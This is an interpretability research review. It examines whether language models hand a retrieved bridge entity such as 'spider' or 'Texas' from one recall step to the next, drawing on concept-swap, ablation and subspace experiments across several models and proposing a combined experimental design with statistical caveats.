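In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a swap exchanges the coordinates of two concepts. The J-lens directions for the original and the new concept form the columns of a matrix V, and c holds the two coordinates that best reproduce the activation. The swapped activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. In a toy example, the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2, 0, 3). Its coordinates are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". The swap turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 3), which still has a length of about 3.6, while deleting the spider would shorten it to 3. Swapping between two directions of equal length never changes the activation's length, so normalisation doesn't rescale everything else. This removes one source of disturbance, although an ant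 in a context about spinning webs may still be an unusual combination.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated the test on the 50 two-hop prompts from the ablation experiment, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The replacement's answer ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

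In these results, the "ant" direction might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would install the answer without any second lookup. He and Wu's three-answer transplant was built to avoid this problem. Gurnee and colleagues checked for it by also swapping the answers, "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked by installing the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

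In the earlier comparison of the two parts, most of the effect came from the part of the bridge entity inside the J-space. Swapping only that part changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 60 percent for swapping the raw J-lens directions.

### Deleting and replacing in the same trials

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to bridge entities longer than one token, such as "black hole" in a prompt whose answer is "event horizon". They put the phrase in a fixed prompt and used the model's activations over the next few words to get a direction for the whole phrase. They then edited 1,200 pairs of prompts, both ways, on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

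They also tested each half of the swap separately, so this experiment is the most direct comparison of deletion with replacement. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Edit | New entity's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old entity and add the new one | 28–60% | 4–32% |
| Only add the new one | 20–58% | 8–49% |
| Only delete the old one | 4–5% | 30–43% |
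| Add a random direction | 2–5% | 90–97% |

Deleting the bridge entity pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials, but the new entity's answer appeared hardly more often than after a random edit. The deletion alone therefore shows that the direction mattered, but not that later layers used it to determine which entity to look up.

The random control matches the size of the addition, not the deletion, so the table doesn't show that an equally large random deletion would be harmless. Ranking in the top ten is also easier than ranking first, the criterion for success that Gurnee and colleagues used.

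### Replications on other models

The main counterexample is in Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the bridge swap on Qwen 3.6 27B. The bridge swap had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked strictly better.

Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. Given a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might connect champagne with a general "Frenchness", recognise separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get Paris, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. The directions for "France" and "Paris" would then both consist largely of Frenchness, so swapping either should have a similar effect. But the depth result on Claude is hard to explain if the two directions are nearly interchangeable, because the bridge swap was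 much more effective than the answer swap in the middle layers.

Nanda's explanation is plausible but untested. A test would compare prompts like the champagne one with prompts whose answers, like leg counts, lack that relation to the bridge entity. The model may also be part of the reason. Of the five models Gong and colleagues tested, this Qwen model responded least to bridge swaps. The new answer reached the top ten in 28 percent of its trials, compared with 46 to 60 percent for the other models.

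Another way to check for an installed answer is to use the same swap on several questions. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed as predicted. This rules out a "China" direction that merely contains "Beijing", which should have changed only the first answer, but a general "Chineseness" could still produce all three. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength.

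Among much smaller models, the results differ sharply between GPT-2 and Qwen3. In GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters, bridge swaps failed on all 22 of the two-hop questions the models had answered correctly, even though the bridge entity was readable through the lens for 13 of them. In the same test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, swaps succeeded in 3 of 8, 11 of 28 and 18 of 37 cases, or 38 to 49 percent. The samples are small. The 95 percent interval is 0 to about 15 percent for GPT-2, and 9 to 76 percent for the Qwen3 result of 3 in 8.

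The GPT-2 result shows that a swap can fail even when the bridge entity is readable. It doesn't rule out that GPT-2 can pass a bridge entity from the first hop to the second, because the two models answered only 22 of 180 questions correctly and may have memorised those answers as single associations.

### Where the bridge entity is used

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the bridge entity at every position, so their results don't show where the model reads it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited one token at one layer of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. Their prompts had the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with Texas as the bridge entity and Austin as the answer.

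The lens showed "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the final word, "is", from layer 23. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". The same kind of swap worked for 92 percent of 40 pairs of US cities and 98 percent of pairs of world cities, while random edits of the same size never worked. At the final word, the swap worked for at most 8 percent of the US pairs and 22 percent of the world pairs. On the Dallas prompt, swapping at "is" made the model name California instead of its capital.

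Copying whole activations from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer only at the city's position through layer 24, and only at the final word from layer 25. The information the model needed to produce "Austin" had therefore moved to the final word by layer 25, but changing the readable "Texas" there rarely redirected the answer.

This is strong evidence that one lookup uses the result of another, and it also limits what ablating at every position can show. "Capital" comes before "Dallas" in these prompts, so the model could look up both Texas and Austin at the city token and pass only the result to later positions. Removing "Texas" everywhere would break the answer without showing that only one of the two copies mattered.

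For 77 percent of the world cities, the capital became readable no later than the country, which looks like a memorised link from city to capital. But when the country was swapped, nearly all the answers changed to match. Either the order in which the lens reads the country and capital is a poor guide to the order in which the model computes them, or the country directions contain a good deal of information about the capital. Swapping the answer at the city would help decide between these explanations.

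A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the J-lens directions may not capture it. When Zahedi and colleagues tried swaps on prompts asking for antonyms and French translations, the swaps succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. Copying the whole activation succeeded 80 to 88 percent of the time, so the information was there but the J-lens directions didn't capture it. On Claude, too, swaps failed mostly for concepts whose directions were only weakly active beforehand. The success rate from copying the whole activation is therefore a good upper limit to compare a failed swap against.

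Stronger swaps are not always better. Zahedi and colleagues added the new state at four times the strength of the old one, so the swap no longer preserved the activation's length. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for reading and swapping J-lens concepts in open models, swaps on smaller models can easily overshoot and may need fewer layers.

### The same information used in two ways

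Swaps can also test whether two tasks use the same copy of a piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the words of the question that followed. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern held across eight passages.

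The edit was the same across tasks, so a larger disturbance on one of them can't explain the difference. But the Spanish passage was still in the prompt, and the model could use it to identify the language again. A direct query that names its subject has the same advantage.

Another experiment avoids much of that difficulty. Claude read text with lines of roughly equal length while a swap at every position replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "65" instead of "46". When it only had to continue the text, it broke the line in the same place as before, and no numbers had appeared in the J-space. Over eleven passages, the model evidently used the line length for both tasks but put it in the J-space only when the question required it, so continuing the text relied on information held elsewhere.

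### Keeping only the subspace

An ablation asks whether the model needs a subspace. Keeping only the subspace, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did to find theirs, asks whether the subspace is enough:

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

The researchers asked each model to say whether a short argument was valid, answering 1 or 2. One dimension was enough to preserve performance in Gemma-4-12B, and two were enough in Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the two models, ablating the subspace lowered accuracy from 99 to 51 percent, which is about chance. Scores on factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the subspace, accuracy was 99 percent on logic and at or below chance on the other tasks. The logic results also held for made-up words and for kinds of phrasing that the researchers hadn't used to find the subspace.

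This is a much better dissociation than an ablation alone could provide, since the subspace is enough for one task and unnecessary for others. Still, "valid or invalid" is a binary fact that one dimension can carry, and the chosen layers are close to where a probe could first read the verdict. In Qwen, the activations in the subspace separate by validity, so the subspace may only carry the verdict after other parts of the model have computed it. In Gemma, the activations cluster by the form of the argument, which is harder to explain that way.

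The finding on factual knowledge should also be read cautiously because the test offered two answers to choose from. As with MMLU on Claude, a model might recognise a fact in that format but fail to produce it unaided. The answer format also affected results in the last layer studied, where Qwen's logic subspace controlled how the model printed "1" or "2". Ablating it reduced the score to zero on a version of MMLU with answers labelled 1 and 2, but did not affect the score on the same questions labelled A and B.

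PrOntoQA, which requires deductions of one to three steps about invented categories, was the task closest to a composed query. Performance fell both when the subspace was ablated and when only the subspace was kept, so multi-step deduction apparently needs the subspace and something outside it. We should expect the same of a subspace that passes a bridge entity between hops, because a model that has retrieved "spider" still can't answer if it has lost the information that the question is about legs.

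### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

Researchers often support an ablation result by showing that a probe can read the relevant information from the ablated part and that restoring the part's original activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found that all three results can hold even when the activation carries nothing reusable.

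The clearest example comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where ablating five attention heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting times, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. A probe could read task information from the heads. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82 percent of the effect of removing that head.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. The head carried something general about the prompt, not an instruction to add. Restoring the prompt repaired the damage in eight main cases, but none of them passed the transfer test.

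A related test used expressions such as (a + b) × c. In the same model, Quirke found a direction that clearly separated inner additions from inner subtractions, but adding it never made the model carry out the other operation. It succeeded in 0 of 32 cases for each operation, with a 95 percent interval extending to 10.9 percent. For one of the two operations, the edit barely affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

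Some part of the model may still carry the operation despite these failures. Quirke's method could recover a known task direction when the prompt left the task open, but not when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method overrode the prompt in only one of three training runs.

The bridge swaps passed the kind of test that these heads failed, possibly because models represent entities such as Texas in a reusable form but don't do the same with operations such as addition. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments used different models and edited different components. Either way, a bridge swap needs a control like Quirke's. Copying the bridge entity's coordinates from another prompt that also implies a spider should leave the answer "8" unchanged.

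### A combined design

No published experiment has combined all of these tests on the same questions. One that did could start with 200 composed queries about 50 bridge entities, preferring pairs like spiders and leg counts to pairs like France and Paris. Each composed query needs three kinds of direct query for comparison:

- its matched hops, in several wordings
- a harder direct query with the same starting margin
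- the second hop with its subject hidden from later layers

On a direct query about a spider, the model might undo the ablation by looking at the word "spider" again. To test this, a researcher can let the model read the word normally up to the first ablated layer, then stop later positions from attending to it. If the intact model still answers correctly with this block in place, the researcher can add the ablation and see whether direct recall now suffers more. If the block alone ruins the answer, it should start a few layers later. Rewording the query to avoid the name wouldn't work, because describing the spider instead turns the direct query into a composed one.

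The researcher would then ablate the subspace at several strengths, varying the range of layers and the number of directions. The number of directions matters because, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found, a model can rebuild one deleted direction more easily than ten. Any exemption for likely output tokens should cover the same tokens in both types of query. The main control would remove an equally large concept irrelevant to the question, such as Lisbon in the earlier example. Bridge and answer swaps would run over the same layers, with copied activations as the upper bound.

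For every query, the report should give accuracy, the margin, the log-probability and any wrong answer. In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, most of Gemma's errors were intermediate answers, such as naming Florida when asked for the capital of Tampa's state. An ablated model that answers "spider" when asked for a number of legs has kept the bridge entity and failed at the second lookup.

The table sets out what the explanations predict. A dash means that an explanation makes no clear prediction.

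| Measurement | The subspace carries the retrieved fact | The subspace hands over the bridge entity | Both recall steps weaken | Composed queries have thin margins | The edit disturbs longer computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on matched hops | Second hop falls, unless the model recovers | Holds | Falls as far as the product rule requires | Holds | Holds |
| Second hop with its subject hidden | Falls | Falls if the lookup is still to come | Same as without hiding | Same as without hiding | Same as without hiding |
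| Direct queries with the same starting margin | Fall | Hold | Fall somewhat less than composed ones | Fall as far as composed ones | Fall less than composed ones |
| Composed queries after removing an irrelevant concept | Hold | Hold | – | – | Fall |
| Bridge swap | Original answer | New entity's answer | – | – | Errors |
| Answer swap | Works where the ablation starts to hurt | Works only in later layers | – | – | – |
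| Keeping only the subspace | Answer survives | Answer is lost | – | – | – |

The bridge swap and the direct queries with equal margins are the most useful rows because the hand-off and fragility explanations predict different results there. Accuracy on the matched hops can't separate the two explanations, even though it is the measurement most obviously missing from the Claude experiment.

### What 50 prompts can show

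With 50 prompts, a swap success rate of 70 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 82 percent, and a rate of 54 percent has one of about 39 to 68 percent. Both intervals are far above the few percent that lucky errors should produce, so we can rule out that explanation. But these rates alone don't show that the swap works better on Sonnet than on Haiku. For example, if 12 prompts worked only on Sonnet and 4 only on Haiku, which would give the observed difference of 16 points, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.08.

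Near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 prompts and 7 points with 200. Getting it down to 5 takes about 385. Related prompts make matters worse. If m prompts share each bridge entity and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifty prompts about ten animals, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17, and the margin of error grows to 24 points. A small experiment should therefore use 50 different bridge entities before it adds second questions about any of them.

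Small samples cause the most trouble when an explanation predicts no change. Even if a model still answers all 50 direct queries correctly after ablation, its direct recall could have fallen by several points. A loss that size hardly matters beside a 60-point drop on composed queries, but it could account for most of a 10-point drop.

### Reading the results

The hand-off explanation would have strong support if bridge swaps produced the new answers, if they worked in earlier layers than answer swaps do, and if the ablation spared direct queries whose margins equal those of the multi-hop queries. Experiments on Claude have found the first two results. Experiments on Gemma have found the first, though the swap works at one position and hardly at all at another. Nobody seems to have tested the third.

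Fragility alone would better explain the ablation gap if removing Lisbon did as much damage as removing the spider, or if ablation hurt direct queries as much as composed queries with equal margins. In either case, successful swaps would still show that the model uses the bridge entity, but not that losing it caused the gap.

The storage explanation is the hardest to support. The evidence for it would be strongest if the second hop failed once its subject was hidden, bridge swaps did nothing, and an answer swap worked as soon as the ablation started to hurt recall. Even these results would show only that the subspace carries "eight" after the model has retrieved it, not which weights encode the fact.

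Several causes will probably contribute to a real result, and logarithms allow a rough division among them. Suppose the ablation lowers composed accuracy from 90 to 30 percent, the matched hops predict a fall to only 80 percent, and removing an irrelevant concept lowers it to 75 percent. The logarithm of accuracy falls by 1.10. Weaker recall accounts for 0.12 of that and general disturbance for 0.18. The remaining 0.80, or about 73 percent, is attributed to the loss of the bridge entity. The true share could be higher, because disturbance also weakens recall, so this calculation counts some of the damage twice. It could be lower if removing the irrelevant concept, despite its equal size, disturbed the later layers less than removing the spider did.
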